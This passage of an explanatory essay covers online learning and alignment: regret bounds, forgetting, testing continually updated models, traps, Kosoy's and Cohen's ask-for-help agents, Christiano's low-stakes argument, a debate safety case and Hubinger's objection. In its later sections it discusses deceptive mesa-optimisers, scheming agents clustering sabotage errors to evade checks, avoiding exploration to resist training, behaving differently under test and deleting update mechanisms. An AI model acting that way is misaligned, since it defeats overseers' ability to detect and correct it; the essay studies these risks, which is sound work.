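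Users' replies still contain usable information. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's original answer with what the model would have done after seeing the user's reply, and trains the model on the difference. Training on real conversations this way improved alignment and instruction-following on standard benchmarks without degrading other abilities. The method gives the developer a training signal without explicit ratings, but it does not provide the loss of every possible answer.

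### Forgetting

Gradient descent can also undo earlier learning. Forgetting a skill adds no regret until a user needs that skill again. Suppose users alternate between stretches of questions about tax and about travel, and one fixed network could handle both. If the learner makes 1,000 extra errors each time it has to relearn a topic, it will have made a million extra errors after 1,000 changes of topic. With convex losses, the bound DG√T limits the total regret from such relearning, but without convexity that regret can grow in proportion to the length of the run.

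Theorists have begun to analyse forgetting directly, mostly in linear or otherwise simplified models. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) consider a learner that works through a series of tasks and sees each example once. They measure forgetting as the increase in the distance between the learner's parameters and an old task's best parameters, from the end of that task to the end of the series. For convex losses, they prove upper bounds on this increase that depend on the amount of data per task, the order of the tasks and the distances between the tasks' best parameters. More data per task doesn't always help, because the noise in the updates also accumulates. In the paper's experiments with small neural networks, accuracy was higher when there was less data per task.

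Manufacturers face this problem in predictive maintenance, where a model uses sensor data to predict when a machine needs servicing. New product configurations keep entering production while older ones remain in use, and factories often can't store all their old sensor data for retraining. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) compared methods on Bosch data covering 25 configurations over five years. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to the baselines. These included fine-tuning and online learning methods, which also update the model, so the choice of update method mattered. In related work with Bosch, *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reconstructs old training data from the network and mixes them with the new data.

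Maintenance data also have a gap that better training can't fill. If the company replaces a part in time, nobody finds out when it would have failed.

How much a language model forgets depends on the training method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers, improved the new skill at the expense of old ones. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own answers, reached similar scores on the new task with little loss elsewhere. Forgetting closely tracked the relative entropy between the new model's outputs and the original's on the new task. A small test network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when it was trained on supervised data designed to minimise this quantity. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to help because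 it tends to find solutions close to the original model.

It doesn't always prevent forgetting, though. *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) followed a model through the early steps of training on a new skill. Without a cue, its accuracy on the previous skill fell to zero with both fine-tuning and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours attempts with above-average scores. At that point, a cue identifying the right skill brought accuracy back to 77% after fine-tuning and 84% after GRPO. The model could still do the task but no longer recognised when to do it. With further training, it could lose the ability to do the task even with the cue.

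Mixing a small amount of old data into later training can greatly reduce the accuracy a model loses. In one experiment in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), later training lowered a model's accuracy by 13.1 percentage points. When 6.25% of each batch consisted of the model's own earlier training texts, the drop was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The later training was fairly gentle, and the researchers did not test the remedy on harsher forms.

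### Christiano's case for a similar bound

Christiano accepts that gradient descent has a proven √T regret bound only for convex losses, but he expects something similar to hold for neural networks. In an argument he calls heuristic, he measures regret against the best network that gradient descent can learn, because any failure to find the best possible network handicaps aligned and unaligned models alike. For alignment, the comparator is an aligned model about as capable as the one in training. Any satisfactory alignment scheme needs an explanation of why such a model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano thinks a regret bound against that model would require basically the same thing. He was prepared to change his mind if experiments showed problems with online bounds.

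The experiments on forgetting show a limited problem. In the replay experiment, gradient descent kept the old skill when a sixteenth of each batch was old data, so a network with both skills was learnable. Without the old data, gradient descent moved away from that network. "Learnable" therefore has to mean learnable from the stream in the order it arrives, which makes the comparator weaker than Christiano's argument suggests.

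A popular assistant is less likely to lose common skills than this experiment implies, because its users' mixed requests rehearse them in every update. Rare skills are more at risk. A type of request that makes up one in ten million would appear about three times in the 30 million requests between two updates of Tab. Refusing dangerous requests may be such a skill. If updates weaken it while improving everything that users reward, they harm only the aligned behaviour, and the claim that training handicaps both kinds of model equally no longer holds.

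A more direct test is whether a model that updates its weights beats its own frozen version on a stream of tasks. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran this comparison with Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it learned from that task, which is also how regret works. The model updated its weights either with GRPO or with SDPO, which trains it to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful attempt or feedback. Average success rates were:

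| | Frozen weights | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past attempts in context | 28.8% | 27.1% | 37.0% |
| Successful past attempts in context | 49.4% | 48.2% | 51.6% |

GRPO alone beat the frozen model in 19 of 20 streams, which supports Christiano's expectation. SDPO did worse than the frozen model on average, and its success rate on the apps was 44.8%, compared with 57.7% for the frozen model. Updating from use therefore doesn't guarantee low regret even against the model the developer started with.

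Putting past attempts in the context helped far more than either kind of weight update, but it also led the model to skip checks. In the database tasks, the model increasingly submitted an answer without running a query first. Adding GRPO largely restored the habit of querying first. The model made 16 parallel attempts at each task and received an automatic grade for each attempt, so the weight updates had much better feedback than a single user's reaction would provide. The streams had at most 44 tasks, too few to show how regret grows.

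### Testing a model that keeps changing

Updating also gives up one of the main benefits of freezing, that safety tests stay valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses the example of a coding assistant that learns from every conversation to illustrate how a model can become less safe without being attacked. Many users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so an assistant that learns to satisfy them may gradually refuse less. It may also pick up hacking techniques from honest security researchers, or learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test.

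Developers can test every update, as Cursor does. The weights of its Composer model change in steps, so engineers can examine each fixed version and withdraw it if necessary. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise calls for version control and regression testing whenever a robot's learning changes its parameters. Behdin and colleagues add that a frozen policy isn't safe by default either, because its environment changes. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner goes wrong.

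How well frequent releases can be checked depends on the test. Releasing an update every five hours means about 1,750 releases a year. Automatic tests can run on all of them, but experts cannot spend weeks trying to extract dangerous information from each one. Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed. With 10,000 test cases and a pass rate of 90%, chance can easily produce a difference of half a percentage point between two versions. If each update lowered the pass rate by a tenth of a point, comparing it with the previous version would not reliably detect the drop, but after 100 updates, or about three weeks, the loss would be ten points. Comparing each version with a fixed reference would reveal the decline well before then.

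A permanent record of past cases helps too. *ESCROW* (2026) replayed four rounds of feedback from a company's workflow agent, with 210 cases in each. The agent learned by revising a stored bank instead of its weights, but either kind of update can undo earlier fixes. Without a record of resolved cases, later revisions brought back earlier failures, which lowered the success rate on old cases from 0.857 to 0.7. When the system used the record both to write and to test its revisions, the rate stayed near 0.84, and the system learned from new cases about as well as it had without the record.

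The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes logs of what a model has learned, limits on how far it may drift from its tested state before new tests are due, and a separation between the parts that learn and the parts responsible for safety. It describes none of these as fully developed. To separate these parts, developers would have to know which weights produce refusals, but at present the same weights serve both safety and ability.

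Leading laboratories have so far avoided the problem in their general-purpose models. In early 2026, the legal publication Lawfare reported that no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself from everyday use. It named Tab as an example of a specialised model that its developer, Cursor, updates several times a day. Anthropic's rule on model IDs still excludes such updates.

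## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that updates after every round from a perfect reward can still cause irreversible harm in a single round, as when a surgical robot cuts an artery. The bounds discussed so far limit the sum of many small losses, so they are useful when the agent can recover from its mistakes and do better in later rounds.

### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent earns a reward of 1 in every round as long as it chooses action a. If it ever chooses b, it enters a state in which it earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. A second environment swaps the roles of the two actions. The agent can't tell the environments apart before it acts, so no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both, as with the two prompts in Kim and colleagues' example.

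Regret bounds for reinforcement learning usually depend on the assumption that there are no traps. Some theorists assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that the environment restarts after every episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives the example of a driving agent that gets a new car after each crash. Still others judge the agent by ordinary regret, which is measured on the history the agent has created. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object that an agent in a trap counts as successful by this measure.

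Algorithms with bounds of this kind also tend to enter traps because they explore. Suppose an agent has ten actions and picks one at random with probability 1/√t in round t. Over a million rounds it explores about 2,000 times, which loses little reward if it can recover from every mistake. But if one of the ten actions leads to a trap, the agent has an 85% chance of taking that action within 100 rounds and a 99.8% chance within 1,000.

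### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy nevertheless wants to base the case for safe AI on regret bounds. Her learning-theoretic agenda, first set out in 2018, aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She thinks developers may get only one attempt at a very powerful AI system. Tests beforehand would then provide little evidence, and without a theory nobody could tell how well that evidence applies to a more capable system.

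A regret bound suits this purpose because it compares an agent that starts out ignorant with one that knew its environment from the start. If the reward function captures what people want, the bound also limits how far the agent falls short of that. Kosoy therefore looks for ways an agent could learn people's values, and then for regret bounds that cover this learning. She expects the first models to be crude and later ones to need fewer and fewer assumptions.

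Traps are an obstacle to this plan from the start. The agenda begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and maximises its expected reward. These environments include both versions of Kosoy's example, so no agent that has to cope with all of them, including AIXI, has a useful regret bound.

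*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains this in terms of learnability. A set of environments is learnable if one learning method can bring average regret close to zero in each of them, given enough time. Infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's extension of the theory, lets an agent prepare for the worst case within a set of environments when it can't model the true one exactly. But the post concludes that neither theory has a good account of what an agent should do when there may be traps.

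Learnability also guarantees nothing about environments outside the set, as an example from the same post shows. An agent chooses repeatedly between A, which always gives a loss of 1, and B, which gives no loss, and it sees a 0 or a 1 after each choice. It assumes that these digits are random, with fixed probabilities for each action. Suppose it chooses A as long as the digits alternate between 0 and 1, and switches to B for good once the pattern breaks. If the digits are random, it chooses A fewer than three times on average, so its regret is tiny in every environment in the set. But if the digits always alternate, it chooses A for ever. The example is contrived, but the same kind of guarantee would hold for a model that misbehaves only after a rare signal.

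People live among traps and mostly avoid them, and Kosoy has tried to explain how. One of her hypotheses is that one person or a small group can rarely do something that destroys everyone. A critic of the agenda answered that people also avoid traps by thinking. They banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and have avoided nuclear war, without first living through the full consequences of the alternatives. Kosoy replied that learning, in her sense, includes reasoning from a model of the world, and that she wants to know which environments let an agent learn enough about a trap before reaching it. The critic still doubted that an algorithm with a guarantee across many environments could safely make decisions for a whole civilisation, because an agent that eventually becomes optimal in all of them has to test even the possibilities it thinks unlikely.

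### Delegating to an adviser

Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent hand over single decisions to an adviser, such as a person who already knows where the traps are. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser's habits. It then works as follows:

1. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and plans the best course of action under it.
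2. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters a trap.
3. If the check fails, the agent delegates. The adviser acts, and the agent observes the action and its result.
4. The agent updates its beliefs, drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, and after a fixed number of rounds draws a new one.

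In the example with two actions, the agent needs to delegate only once, because the adviser takes the harmless action, which rules out one of the two environments.

The adviser doesn't have to be good at the task. Kosoy requires only that it never destroys long-term value and that in every state it has at least a small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. An adviser that chooses at random among harmless actions qualifies, though its own regret would be high. The agent can do better because it learns from rewards which harmless action is best.

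Kosoy's agent gives later rewards less weight, so in effect it plans over a limited number of rounds, H. Its regret is of the order of H^(3/4), and it delegates of the order of H^(1/4) times. For a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 32, leaving out large factors. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and an ε of 0.1, the factor for regret is at least 80, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The regret bound then exceeds the total reward until H reaches about 46 million. The theorem also assumes that the number of states is finite and that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses.

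The assumption of an adviser drew the most criticism. Jessica Taylor asked how an adviser could judge an AI system's options without understanding its reasoning. If the system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the adviser knows nothing about reactors, the adviser's next action may well be disastrous. Kosoy suggested that the adviser keep a diary of its reasoning. An agent that learned to behave like the adviser would also keep one, and the adviser could read the agent's diary before taking over. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring the AI system to be transparent. Kosoy agreed that one could call it that, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning method itself.

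The adviser must also be ready to take over in any round, which Kosoy considers unrealistic for an AI system that acts much faster than people. Treating a long stretch of actions as one decision would avoid the constant interruptions, but the number of possible decisions would grow exponentially with the length of the stretch, and so would the regret bound.

### Imitation that asks when in doubt

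Cohen and colleagues drop the reward altogether. Their agent tries only to act as a human demonstrator would, in an environment that never restarts. It keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. In each round:

1. It selects the most probable models. A number α sets how improbable a model may be and still count.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives to it.
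3. It chooses an action with these lowest probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two models of a doctor remain. One assigns 70% probability to treatment A and 30% to B, and the other assigns 50% to each. The imitator chooses A with probability 50% and B with probability 30%, and asks the doctor in the other 20% of cases. If one model assigned 100% to A and the other 100% to B, the imitator would always ask.

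Suppose the imitator initially assigns probability w to the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the selected models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take, because the true model assigns that action zero probability. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, this protection lasts forever with probability at least 99%.

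The guarantee is much weaker for things the demonstrator does rarely. An event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator provably stays unlikely under the imitator, but the bound on the imitator's probability shrinks extremely slowly as the demonstrator's probability falls. With these values, two actions and 1,000 rounds, the bound falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is smaller than 1 divided by a number with seven million digits.

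The bound on queries is loose too. If there are A possible actions, the cubes of the query probabilities, added up over all rounds, come to at most

A × (24/w + 12) / α³

in expectation. Since this is finite, the imitator asks less and less often. But in the example it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which would allow the imitator to ask in every round for longer than any system will run.

In practice, the imitator can ask for help far less often than the theorem's bound allows. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, whose fixed preferences the agent knows by intuition. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about three-eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations. The theorem's bound for this simulation is about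 10⁵⁰ requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

Two of the conditions are hard to meet. The true model of the demonstrator has to be on the list, and the developer has to set α well below w without knowing its value. Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for estimating w.

*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, by the same researchers, presents the result as a way to limit what a mesa-optimiser could achieve. A mesa-optimiser is a learned model that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the one it was trained for. If such a model predicts the demonstrator well for a while and then tries to steer the imitator towards its own goal, its predictions will disagree with the true model's, and the imitator will ask for help. Christiano saw two obstacles. First, the true model might start with far less probability than the treacherous ones, perhaps by a factor of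 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and the imitator would then have to consider impossibly many models. Second, training a neural network is more like searching for the single most plausible model than like comparing many.

### How many questions are enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that even a cleverer agent could not, in general, manage with few questions. In their model, each round carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent's score is its chance of surviving all T rounds. Low average regret does not guarantee a good score. An agent with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per round does well on average, but its chance of surviving a million rounds is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

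The proof uses inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose an adversary divides this range into 10,000 sections and randomly picks which of two actions is right in each. A wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of being fatal, and half that on average. An agent that asks a mentor 1,000 questions learns the right action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the rest. Over a million rounds, it guesses wrong about 450,000 times and has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving, while the mentor, who knows the right actions, would be certain to survive.

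The agent can do better if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable online, for example one with a finite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues also assume that an action the mentor took for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Their agent runs a version of Hedge over the possible policies to keep the number of mistakes low. It asks the mentor for help at random from time to time. To limit the harm from each mistake, it also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier one for which the mentor took the proposed action.

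As T grows, the total extra risk of catastrophe falls towards zero, and so does the share of rounds with a question. How fast depends on the number of features, n, that describe an input. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the figures for a million rounds are:

| Features | Extra risk of catastrophe | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 720,000 |

With ten features, the agent asks in most rounds, and the bound still allows a 50% chance of disaster. Real tasks have far more features, so the theorem gives a useful practical guarantee only if a few of them capture what matters for safety.

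The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with traps, no restarts and infinitely many states. Like policy regret, it compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but goes through its own history. Both the regret and the number of questions the agent asks grow more slowly than T. Plaut's agent only approaches its mentor's performance, whereas Kosoy's can surpass a mediocre adviser. However, Plaut's agent doesn't need a list of possible environments.

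### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Christiano sets traps aside and asks what remains of the alignment problem without them. In 2021 he defined a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long time matters. In such a situation, a developer could train the model on the decisions it actually faces and correct its mistakes before they add up.

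The formal version needs three quantities. U_t(y) is the expected utility if the AI system outputs y in round t and an aligned model makes every later decision. The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference that the choice of output can make to this utility in any round. The delay, k, is the number of rounds before a new version that has learned from a decision can go into use. The goal is a total utility within the order of ρk√T of what an aligned model would have achieved. The argument that online training can reach this goal has four steps:

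1. Begin with a run in which an aligned model makes every decision, and replace its decisions with the real system's one round at a time. The total loss is the sum of the changes in utility, which are the differences between U_t for the aligned output and for the real one.
2. No single difference exceeds ρ.
3. If the developer has an accurate objective, training can reduce these differences in the very situations the system meets, so nobody has to foresee them.
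4. A learner with a regret bound of the order of √T then loses at most the order of ρ√T, or ρk√T with the delay.

The proof of the last step covers only convex losses, and for neural networks Christiano relies on his heuristic argument. Step 3 is also an idealisation, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will know for years. He therefore expects to settle for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation.

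For a million rounds and a delay of 100, k√T is 100,000. Ignoring constants, the bound depends on the stakes as follows:

| Most that one decision can cost | Bound on the total shortfall |
|---|---|
| A ten-millionth of all value | 1% |
| A millionth | 10% |
| A hundred-thousandth | 100% |
| A hundredth | 1,000 times all value |

The bound is vacuous if one decision can destroy a hundredth of all value, and even if it can destroy only a hundred-thousandth. For convex losses, running several learners in rotation replaces k with roughly √k, which would lower the bound in the second row to 1% of all value but leave the bound in the last row at 100 times all value.

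Christiano notes that the shortfall becomes relatively small if the system runs for long enough. This holds if the total value at stake grows with the number of decisions, T. If each decision can lose at most 1/T of the total, the shortfall is at most k/√T of the total. With k = 100, that is 10% after a million decisions and 1% after 100 million. But if the total is fixed and each decision can still lose a millionth of it, the bound reaches 100% after 100 million decisions.

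The definition of ρ also covers traps. U_t is defined as if an aligned model takes over after round t, so an output that disables the training process or seizes control of the servers changes U_t enormously. If even one such output is available, ρ is close to the total value at stake. Christiano therefore requires that no AI system can corrupt its training or take resources from people faster than developers can retrain it.

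He thinks AI can be unsafe even when the stakes are low. If people can't understand what the systems are doing, things could go wrong in thousands of tiny steps, none of which looks bad to the people giving feedback. The low-stakes setting is useful to him because it separates the task of finding a good objective from the task of preventing sudden catastrophes, which the argument doesn't address.

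### A safety case that depends on continued training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to a concrete system. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company inside a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, and after perhaps 12 hours it returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, for example through false results.

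The agent learns through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the systems close to the best possible play.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit ε.
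4. The setting tolerates that many errors.

Claim 3 depends on training that never stops. While the agent is in use, debates evaluate its every answer and action, and the developer retrains it every k steps with the same reward used in the original training. A frozen agent would have no such protection if new kinds of question caused it to make mistakes, or if it had only pretended to be honest during training.

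In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give the corresponding regret bound, which is of the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term covers the mistakes that remain even when both sides play the game well. With stakes of a millionth, a delay of 100, a million rounds and an ε′ of 1%, it adds one percentage point to the 10% from the first term. But like the extra loss from a faulty reward, it grows in proportion to T, and after 100 million rounds it is as large as the first term.

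For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error and ask how many errors an agent would need to sabotage a piece of research. Suppose sabotage requires 20 errors, and the agent takes 2,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, for an average of 2 errors per run. If the errors were independent, the chance of making 20 in one run would be less than one in ten trillion. But a scheming agent could behave perfectly in nine runs and make all 20 errors in the tenth. It would have the same average but succeed in 10% of runs. The case therefore also needs evidence about how errors cluster. One safeguard is to debate the finished paper several times with a separately trained checker, and to use the paper only if it passes every time.

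The largest gap is the lack of what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, evidence that the agent isn't deliberately avoiding well-rewarded strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. Nobody knows how to obtain one, and Buhl and colleagues judge that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques. In a high-stakes setting, claims 3 and 4 both fail. One idea for that setting is to apply the same kind of training to candidate actions before the agent carries out any of them.

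Continued training also makes the evidence go out of date. As the agent improves, it may find ways to sabotage research with fewer than 20 bad actions, which Buhl and colleagues list as one of the weak points of their case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases more generally for paying too little attention to how a system's hazards change over its lifetime. Tracking those changes is a central purpose of safety cases in established safety-critical industries.

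### Hubinger's objection

In an online discussion, someone asked whether mesa-optimisers would still be a serious threat if models kept updating throughout deployment. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the term, thought that updating changes very little. At step t, an online learner is a model that has trained on the first t − 1 steps and is now in use for one more, so it is as likely to have a hidden goal as any model with that much training. If it causes a catastrophe during that step, the next update comes too late, because a catastrophe is by definition irreversible. Hubinger added that online learning can be more dangerous than ordinary training, because ordinary training usually takes place in a sandbox and online learning doesn't.

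The questioner accepted that a hidden goal would be just as likely, but suggested that the prospect of being corrected quickly might deter a deceptive model from acting on it. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but wasn't sure it would be good, since an early, recoverable misdeed would serve as a warning. A deceptive model would eventually act anyway, even if it had to do so without being sure the time was right. Another participant said such a model might escape the updates by doing what training rewards until it could edit its own code, then deleting the part that allows updates and pursuing its own goal.

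Hubinger and the questioner also disagreed about what to aim for. The questioner was pessimistic about worst-case guarantees and wanted researchers to estimate the probability of a catastrophe instead. Hubinger thought researchers could achieve such guarantees with adversarial training and tools for inspecting a model's reasoning. He thought probability estimates based on past behaviour were hard to apply, because a model may move from situations where betrayal can't succeed to one where it can. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject the argument from deceptive models, and five other arguments, as applied to AI systems trained to imitate humans.

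The equivalence is correct for any single step, so a promise to keep learning does not protect against a mistake that needs only one step. Christiano had told Dai much the same. But a frozen model is used for many steps after its last update, while each version of an online learner is used for only one. Suppose a model destroys a thousandth of all value in every round, and the developer needs 100 rounds to notice the behavior and train it out. The updated model destroys a tenth of all value before it is corrected, while the frozen one destroys everything within 1,000 rounds. If a single act is enough to destroy everything, the two are equally dangerous.

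Asking for help works differently, because the agent asks before it acts. If Cohen and colleagues' imitator were frozen after step t − 1, it would still compare the same models at step t and ask whenever they disagreed. As long as the true model of the demonstrator was among them, the frozen imitator would never do anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do, however the inputs changed. But it would no longer learn from the answers, so it would ask about the same unfamiliar situation every time it came up, and the demonstrator would have to stay available for as long as the system was in use.
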